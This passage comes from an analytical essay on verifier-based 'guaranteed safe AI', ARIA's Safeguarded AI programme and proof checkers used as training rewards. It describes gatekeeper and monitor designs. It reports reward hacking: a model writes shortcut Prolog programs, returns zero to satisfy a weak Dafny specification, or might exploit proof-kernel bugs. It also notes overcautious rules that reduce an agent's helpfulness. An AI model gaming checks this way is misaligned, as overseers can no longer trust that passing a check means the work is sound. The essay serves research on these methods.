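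They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof. Bridge engineers calculate loads, add a safety margin and inspect the bridge, but they don't prove that it will stand.

### The three parts, for a power grid

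The proposal consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Balancing a power grid is a convenient example because supply has to match demand at every moment. It is also one of the first uses Dalrymple (2024) considered in *Safeguarded AI* for a British research programme based on the same idea.

Suppose an AI decides every half hour how much power the gas stations of a small region should generate:

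```
world model:     demand is between 980 and 1,020 megawatts
                 wind supplies between 250 and 350 megawatts
                 a battery can add up to 50 megawatts
specification:   supply can always cover demand
AI's plan:       gas supplies 700 megawatts
```

The verifier looks for a case that the model allows and the specification forbids. If demand is 1,020 megawatts and wind supplies only 250, gas and the full battery bring the total supply to only 1,000 megawatts, which is 20 too few. The verifier then rejects the plan. If the AI raises gas to 720 megawatts, no such case remains and the plan can go ahead. Excess power is not a problem here because operators can turn the wind turbines down.

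A world model of a real power grid would also need the capacity of every line, how fast each power station can change its output, the charge in each battery, how often equipment fails, and perhaps attacks by hackers. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it can't be exact, to allow for more possibilities than could actually happen. The range for wind does this. It is less precise than a forecast, but the proof holds as long as the wind stays within it.

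"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can inspect, is at level 1. A model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, which a grid operator could reasonably hope to reach. A model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model, and the specification must instead hold in every possible world.

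Dalrymple wants AI systems to propose pieces of the model, drawing on scientific papers, measurements and conversations with engineers. People would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code, but they wouldn't write the whole model by hand, as Cyc's builders tried to do with common sense.

The specification for a real grid would have to allow for bad luck, because no operator can rule out every blackout. Dalrymple gives an example of such a limit, which in words is:

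```
the probability that
    someone suffers harm if the AI is in control,
    and would not have suffered it if the AI did nothing,
is below 1 in 10,000
```

The second condition excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. On a grid, "did nothing" would have to mean leaving the grid to its present operators. If it meant that nobody balanced supply and demand, the whole region would black out without the AI. Anyone who suffered in a blackout under the AI would then have suffered without it too, so even a terrible controller would pass. The limit also needs a time period. If it applied separately to each half-hour plan, it would allow about 1.75 harmful half hours a year.

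Different programs can do the verifier's two jobs. A powerful AI searches for a proof that the risk is below the limit, and a small, trusted program checks it, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It could approve a controller once, before installation, or check each action during operation and hand control to a backup when a check fails, as in the black-box Simplex design. A monitor would also compare the grid's measurements with the model, in case the wind left its expected range.

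Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees where a proof isn't feasible. The weakest is a risk estimate that approaches a correct upper limit with more computing time. Calling this "guaranteed" overstates it, because nobody knows how far off the estimate is when they have to act on it.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are also among the 17, had already gone further in their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They argue that a system much cleverer than people might get around any barrier that people merely believe to be strong, but that no amount of intelligence can make a proved theorem false. Their examples include chips that provably work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and machines that provably cannot synthesise the DNA of certain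 pathogens.

The proposal is right that a valid proof doesn't get weaker as the AI gets smarter. But every proof about a physical device relies on assumptions, and a clever attacker would target those, much as the Spectre attack exploited processor timing. Calling proof "the only path" also rules out every other method, including ones nobody has invented yet. And even if only proof could guarantee safety, it wouldn't follow that the necessary proofs can be found.

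### Models of bodies and minds

The most obvious objection is that nobody has a good enough model of the things people most want to protect. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes this objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, using the example of the DNA machines. He maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but he thinks proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. In 2022, simulating one exceptionally simple cell for 20 minutes of its life was a notable achievement, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

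The strength of this objection depends on what the machine has to prove. If it only has to refuse a list of known pathogens, it can compare sequences and needs no model of the body. That seems feasible, but it wouldn't catch a new pathogen. If the machine has to prove that any given sequence is harmless, Hatfield-Dodds is right.

A possible middle way is to overestimate the danger. A virus has to enter a cell, so the machine could reject every sequence whose proteins might help a virus do that. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. But predicting which proteins bind to human cells, with no misses, is an unsolved problem. Overestimating also simplifies the model only for the dangers that somebody has listed, and this rule would miss others, such as bacteria that produce toxins.

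Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate and understandable model of people may be impossible, and that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every possibility.

This works well for the grid, where the model doesn't need to predict when people will put the kettle on, because the number of kettles limits how much power they can use. It works badly for a chatbot. A person who reads a message could do almost anything afterwards, including something terrible, so a verifier that considered every possible reaction would have to block nearly every message. The reply therefore holds where physical limits restrict what people can do, but not where the danger is that an AI will persuade or deceive them.

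### Proofs about a model of the world

A second objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. This objection also applies to shields, and even to systems that engineers understand well. Before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to look for faults in the lander's software. They had no proof that it would land safely, because that also depended on the parachutes, the engines and the Martian weather.

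Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, something proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% for each half hour on the grid, that probability is at least 95% over a day, but the lower bound falls to 24% over 30 days. The true probabilities could be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always cause an accident, and a monitor might notice the error in time.

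The formula is correct, but it needs a value for ε. Grid engineers can estimate ε by comparing years of forecasts with what happened, although the future may differ from the past. No such record exists for a new kind of AI in situations that have never occurred, so any value of ε would be close to a guess. Quantifying uncertainty is therefore a good reply for the grid but a poor one for the systems that most worry Dalrymple and colleagues.

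They have two other replies. One is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down where others can criticise them. This seems right, and is probably the best argument for the whole proposal. But some approaches depend less on describing the world than others. Someone who tests a robot in a real kitchen, for example, doesn't have to describe the kitchen first.

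The other reply is that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read or audit, so people would still not have one they could trust.

A buyer also has to know that a proof applies to the actual machine they are buying. A proof about a chip's design does not apply to a chip that the factory made differently, and users of an online service can't see what the service is running. Digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but somebody would still have to inspect the hardware.

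### Where the difficulty goes

Hatfield-Dodds' most general complaint is that the proposal shifts the problem without solving it. People must now ask whether the world model matches reality and whether the verification is sound, instead of whether the AI is safe. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving the problem into a specification can still be progress, because engineers can read a grid's specification and argue about it, which they can't do with billions of learned weights. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that learned networks are far too large to verify, but this matters less if the verifier only checks each plan the network produces, as it did with the 700 megawatts of gas.

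The complaint is much stronger where nobody can measure the harm directly. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves find no satisfactory way to specify what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot. They also warn that an easier measure may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it. This can happen even on a power grid. If the specification counts how many customers lose power, an AI that has to cut somebody off will cut off one hospital rather than a street of twenty houses.

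One answer is to stay within narrow domains. Dalrymple looked for uses that scientists already understand, that are not too chaotic to predict, and that are hard mainly because they have so many parts, such as power grids, supply chains and mobile-phone networks. This answer works, but it leaves out the systems that make the proposal urgent, which are general AI systems that talk to people and act in many domains at once. A safe grid controller also does nothing to stop another company from releasing an agent with no gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent as soon as somebody writes a short loop to carry out the advice.

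The last reply is that AI will do most of the work of building models and finding proofs. For proofs this has turned out to be true, sooner than most people expected. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But in such work the "world" is a processor, whose designers have written down how it should behave. Nothing comparable has happened yet for models of hospitals, economies or diseases. AI can help write those models, but it can't supply the measurements they need if nobody has taken them.

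### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, has put £59 million into the idea. Dalrymple became director of its Safeguarded AI programme and published the first version of his plan in February 2024. He wanted to show, in at least one narrow domain, that an AI behind a gatekeeper could be safer and better at its job than existing systems. Full use in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds.

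He also wanted the main players to agree to use only this method. He calculated that agreeing would be in their interest if the method could deliver safe, very powerful AI in under 15 years and produce more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Both numbers come from a simplified game-theory model.

The plan had three areas, and ARIA has since changed all of them:

| Area | What it was meant to produce | What ARIA did |
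|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Gave it more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | AI that builds the models, finds the proofs and trains controllers that can pass them | Cancelled it in November 2025 |
| Applications | A gatekeeper in real use, for example on a grid | Dropped the main call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity |

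ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning area. It opened the first call in April 2025 and stopped the process in November, shortly before the deadline for the main award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities it was about to pay for.

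Nora Ammann, another of the 17, later took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she moves the £18 million to tooling. She also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can withstand professional hackers. Work on energy and other physical systems is still planned for later.

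ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for dropping the call for physical systems. The plan had assumed that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false, and a gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can get the same model without one.

None of this refutes the technical idea, because nobody has built a gatekeeper for a grid and seen it fail. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area because AI was improving so quickly, which is consistent with the reply that AI would help. The setback is to the political half of the plan, in which governments and companies would agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme has also turned to software, where its critics already agreed that formal methods work. ARIA gave urgency as its reason, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but the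 change leaves the hardest claim untested.

So far the programme has mostly produced research and groundwork. ARIA funded 22 theory projects that together were meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of them as closed. Nine teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, working on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how it operates. The interviews were the same kind of patient questioning that expert systems needed.

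The newest part is a set of eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, admits that formal methods have never become standard in industry and that getting the specification right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". ARIA's programme page reports no finished gatekeeper for a grid or any other physical system, and the programme is due to end in December 2027.

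## How checking tools became training tools

ARIA funds proof tools to make AI safer. But any program that can automatically check whether answers are right can also help train a model to give more right answers. The evidence is clear that proof checkers, at least, improve both safety and capability, although supporters of these methods sometimes hope to improve safety without making AI more capable.

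### From verdict to reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers train a model to reason. They generate several attempts at a problem, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make the successful reasoning more probable. The signal can come from a learned model or from a symbolic program, such as a proof checker. A symbolic program lets developers repeat the cycle millions of times because nobody has to grade the answers.

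The problems must also be the right difficulty. A common training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the chance of a mixed result as 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, where K is the number of attempts and p is the probability that each one succeeds. With four attempts, the chance is 87.5% if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 4% if it succeeds 1% of the time.

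Researchers use other symbolic tools in the same way. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses a PDDL solver's verdict to train a model that turns English into planning problems. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) reward models for solving logic problems with the help of a solver. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) generate planning, logic and algebra problems with solver-checked answers. They found that adding these problems to a model's early training improved its reasoning on other tasks.

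### AlphaProof

The best-documented case is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 individual steps in human-written Lean proofs.
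2. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using the network to suggest tactics and searching through the possible sequences.
4. Lean checked the results. Successful proofs and disproofs became new training data, and the program discarded failed attempts.
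5. The improved network tried again, with more computing time for problems it had failed to solve.

Each tactic cost one point, so a five-step proof scored −5 and a nine-step proof −9, which encouraged short proofs.

Mistranslations did much less harm in AlphaProof's training than they do when a program checks a chatbot against a refund policy. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator was right only 60% of the time when given a single attempt. But AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated statement, and Lean still checks the proof correctly.

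The main training took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days, and the translations took slightly more. Afterwards, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more steps. Training with Lean's proof checks had therefore made the network itself better at finding proofs.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and trained on those too. The times below are for one chip:

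| Computing time per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam university problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, including extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, including extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best rival that Hubert and colleagues list solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

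### Models trained to use Prolog

Mellgren and colleagues tried a similar method in December 2025 with a much smaller budget. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model school arithmetic problems and had it write a Prolog program for each. Prolog ran the program, and the model received a reward for a correct answer and smaller rewards for correct syntax and format.

Suppose a problem asks how many eggs are left if somebody buys three boxes of four and breaks two. Both of these programs give 10:

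```
full:      boxes(3).  per_box(4).  broken(2).
           solve(X) :- boxes(B), per_box(P), broken(K),
                       {X = B * P - K}.

shortcut:  solve(X) :- {X = 12 - 2}.
```

The first program contains the reasoning, so a person can check it. In the second, the model has worked out the 12 in ordinary language and uses Prolog only for the last subtraction. A reward for correct answers is the same for both programs, and the most accurate model mostly learned to write the second kind. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage.

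They then tried rewarding programs that had more logical structure or resembled a reference solution. These are three of their combinations of instructions and rewards:

| Instructions and reward | Correct, one try | Correct, up to 20 tries | Logical structure, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout, basic reward | 85.3% | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Review the reasoning first, reward for structure | 72.0% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
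| State every number as a fact, reward for similarity | 33.1% | 73.6% | 92.5% |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that readable programs reduce accuracy. The middle row suggests that the loss can be small if the model may try again when its program gives no number. The difference between 89.9% and 87.7% is only eight problems out of 375. But the test for structure is crude because it only looks for one extra predicate and one arithmetic constraint.

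Ordinary training on example programs reached at most 79.2%, so the Prolog-based rewards helped. But on the standard test set, the best version scored 80.2%, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 91.6%. The method is therefore more interesting for producing checkable reasoning than for getting the best answers.

### Training against a weak check

An exact checker can still reward the wrong behaviour if the specification is weak. Tan trained a model to write programs in Dafny, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But some specifications were nearly empty. For one puzzle, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the model wrote a program that always returned zero, and Dafny correctly accepted it. Other specifications contained a function that already computed the answer.

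Tan removed the weak tasks from a larger collection, leaving 1,149 of 2,334, and repeated the training. The reward on held-out tasks ended at only 9.7%. A larger model that was given Dafny's error messages and up to four tries improved from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. In a sample of its successes, 87 of 90 came on the first try, so the model had learned to write better programs but had learned little about repairing failed ones.

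*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write the specifications themselves and must withhold reward from empty ones such as "ensures true". *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage from checkers that approve too much. It trains small models against faulty checkers while an exact checker records their true scores. In every repeated run, the model trained against a faulty checker ended with a lower true score than the one trained against the exact checker, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

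This matters for safety because people may later use the same checker to decide whether to trust the model's work. A valid proof stays valid when a model is trained against Lean, but a model trained against a weak check learns to pass it, so passing becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. For example, if a company trains its chatbot against a flawed translation of its refund policy, the chatbot could learn to break the policy where the translation is wrong.

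### Rejecting bad attempts at the time of use

Checkers also raise performance without any training. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will be right 83% of the time. A checker is needed to identify which one. Tan also built a system that splits a Lean task into smaller goals and uses Lean's errors to revise the proofs. On a pilot set, an unchanged model had a success rate of 69.2% with this system, compared with 46.2% when it was only asked to repair its mistakes.

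Bhat and colleagues, whose checks run while the model works, break down their gain on telecom tasks. Only part of it came from enforcing the company's rules:

| Checks in use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| Also rules based on earlier failed runs | 71.1% |
| Also a check for missing actions | 87.7% |

The last check works out which tool calls the agent should make from the customer's request, so it helps the agent do its job more than it serves as a safety measure. Stronger models improved too, with GPT-5.4 Mini rising from 71.5% to 94.7%.

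On a separate safety benchmark, policy rules raised the small model's score from 48.8% to 58.3%, and adding checks based on each request raised it to 72.3%. But the model became less helpful on some tasks it could have completed safely, because vague policies led to overcautious rules.

### Two views of the overlap

In ARIA's interview about the programme's change of course, Dalrymple said that the leading AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on. He said ARIA would release its tools openly so that the companies could use them in training to improve their models' formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs would also make the tools more useful.

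He also argued that a proof kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. A model can pass three tests of a sorting program by storing the three answers, but a proof must cover every list. This is a good reason to prefer proofs, although Tan's results show that models can exploit the specification instead. A model could also exploit a bug in the kernel, since over millions of attempts it might find one by chance and be rewarded for using it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which uses Lean's compiler as the reward, calls in its title for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

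One view is that turning checking tools into training tools speeds up AI under a safety label. Public money meant for safety pays for training material, the labs get more capable models right away, and the gatekeepers that were supposed to control those models still don't exist. The opposite view is that reliability is a capability, so the overlap between safety and capability work is welcome. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that "Safety and alignment are AI capabilities", and that people will pay for them as they give AI more important work. But he doesn't expect this to happen fast enough by itself. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold, and he thinks there will be much less time with AI. He wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety.

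Both views are opinions, and nobody seems to have measured how much safety-funded tools have sped up AI. ARIA's effect is probably small, since DeepMind trained AlphaProof on Lean without ARIA's tools. AI that writes better proofs makes the world safer only if people ask for the proofs. A lab can make its models more capable by training them on Lean and still release unverified software, which gives users no guarantee.

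### Who kept the methods alive

Most of the people who preserved these methods were not trying to build general intelligence. In *The automation of proof* (1995), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes three kinds of programs: those that imitate human deduction, those that search for proofs in any way that works, and those that people guide. He links the first kind to the goal of artificial intelligence. Lean belongs to the third.

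A 2002 book review in American Scientist described automated theorem proving as "a small subspecialty" of a much diminished AI field and reported that programmers seldom attempted proofs of large programs. Clayton, reviewing the same book in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, wrote that program verification "came to promise so much and deliver so little".

Customers who couldn't tolerate certain failures kept the work going. *Mathematics, technology, and trust* traces the US military's interest in provably secure computers back to the 1960s, when several users began sharing one machine. A 1991 British defence standard required proofs for the most safety-critical systems, according to the chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, Princeton University's announcement of a talk by MacKenzie, describes chip makers' use of model checking,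 an automatic search through a design's possible states. Chip makers had a strong commercial reason to use it because they can't easily repair a faulty processor after selling it.

Aerospace engineers developed backup controllers for similar reasons. Planning researchers kept holding competitions, and the one in 2023 supplied hard problems for testing language models. These competitions show that the planning community survived, but they don't show who funded it.

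### New labels for older groups

Some researchers who worked on the older methods now work under newer labels. Kathleen Fisher led DARPA's project on hacker-resistant software and was about to become ARIA's chief executive when ARIA changed course. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, worked on Bhat's checks with a team from Microsoft Research. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

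ARIA's spending on the theory of formal languages and proofs is good evidence that the label "safe AI" can bring money to this kind of research. The evidence for "neurosymbolic", the usual label for combining neural networks with logic, is mostly opinion. Belle, who works in the field, defends logic against the charge that it is old-fashioned by pointing to its role in such combinations. For example, a theory of rules with exceptions, which some critics consider wasted effort, now supports several neurosymbolic systems.

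Reluplex solved a new problem, and proofs about neural networks would have been pointless before people used neural networks for anything important, so it would be unfair to say that these groups merely renamed their old work to attract funds. No published study appears to separate changes of label from changes in the research.

### Why the labs chose proofs before rules

The largest labs probably adopted proof checking sooner than expert rules because Lean's kernel can check a proof of any theorem stated in its language. The rules for a refund policy cover only one company's refunds, and somebody has to write, test and update them. Bhat and colleagues describe the shortage of checkers outside mathematics and programming as a central problem and say that writing them by hand is slow. Hubert and colleagues call automatic feedback from theorem provers "pivotal" for large-scale machine learning.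 Mathematics also has famous problems and contests that make progress easy to advertise, though it is only a guess that this influenced the labs.

Expert rules may also become training tools. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* points out that company policies already written as code provide an exact checker with no extra work, and uses them to train models that explain the policies' decisions. It tests this only on models with 4 billion parameters.
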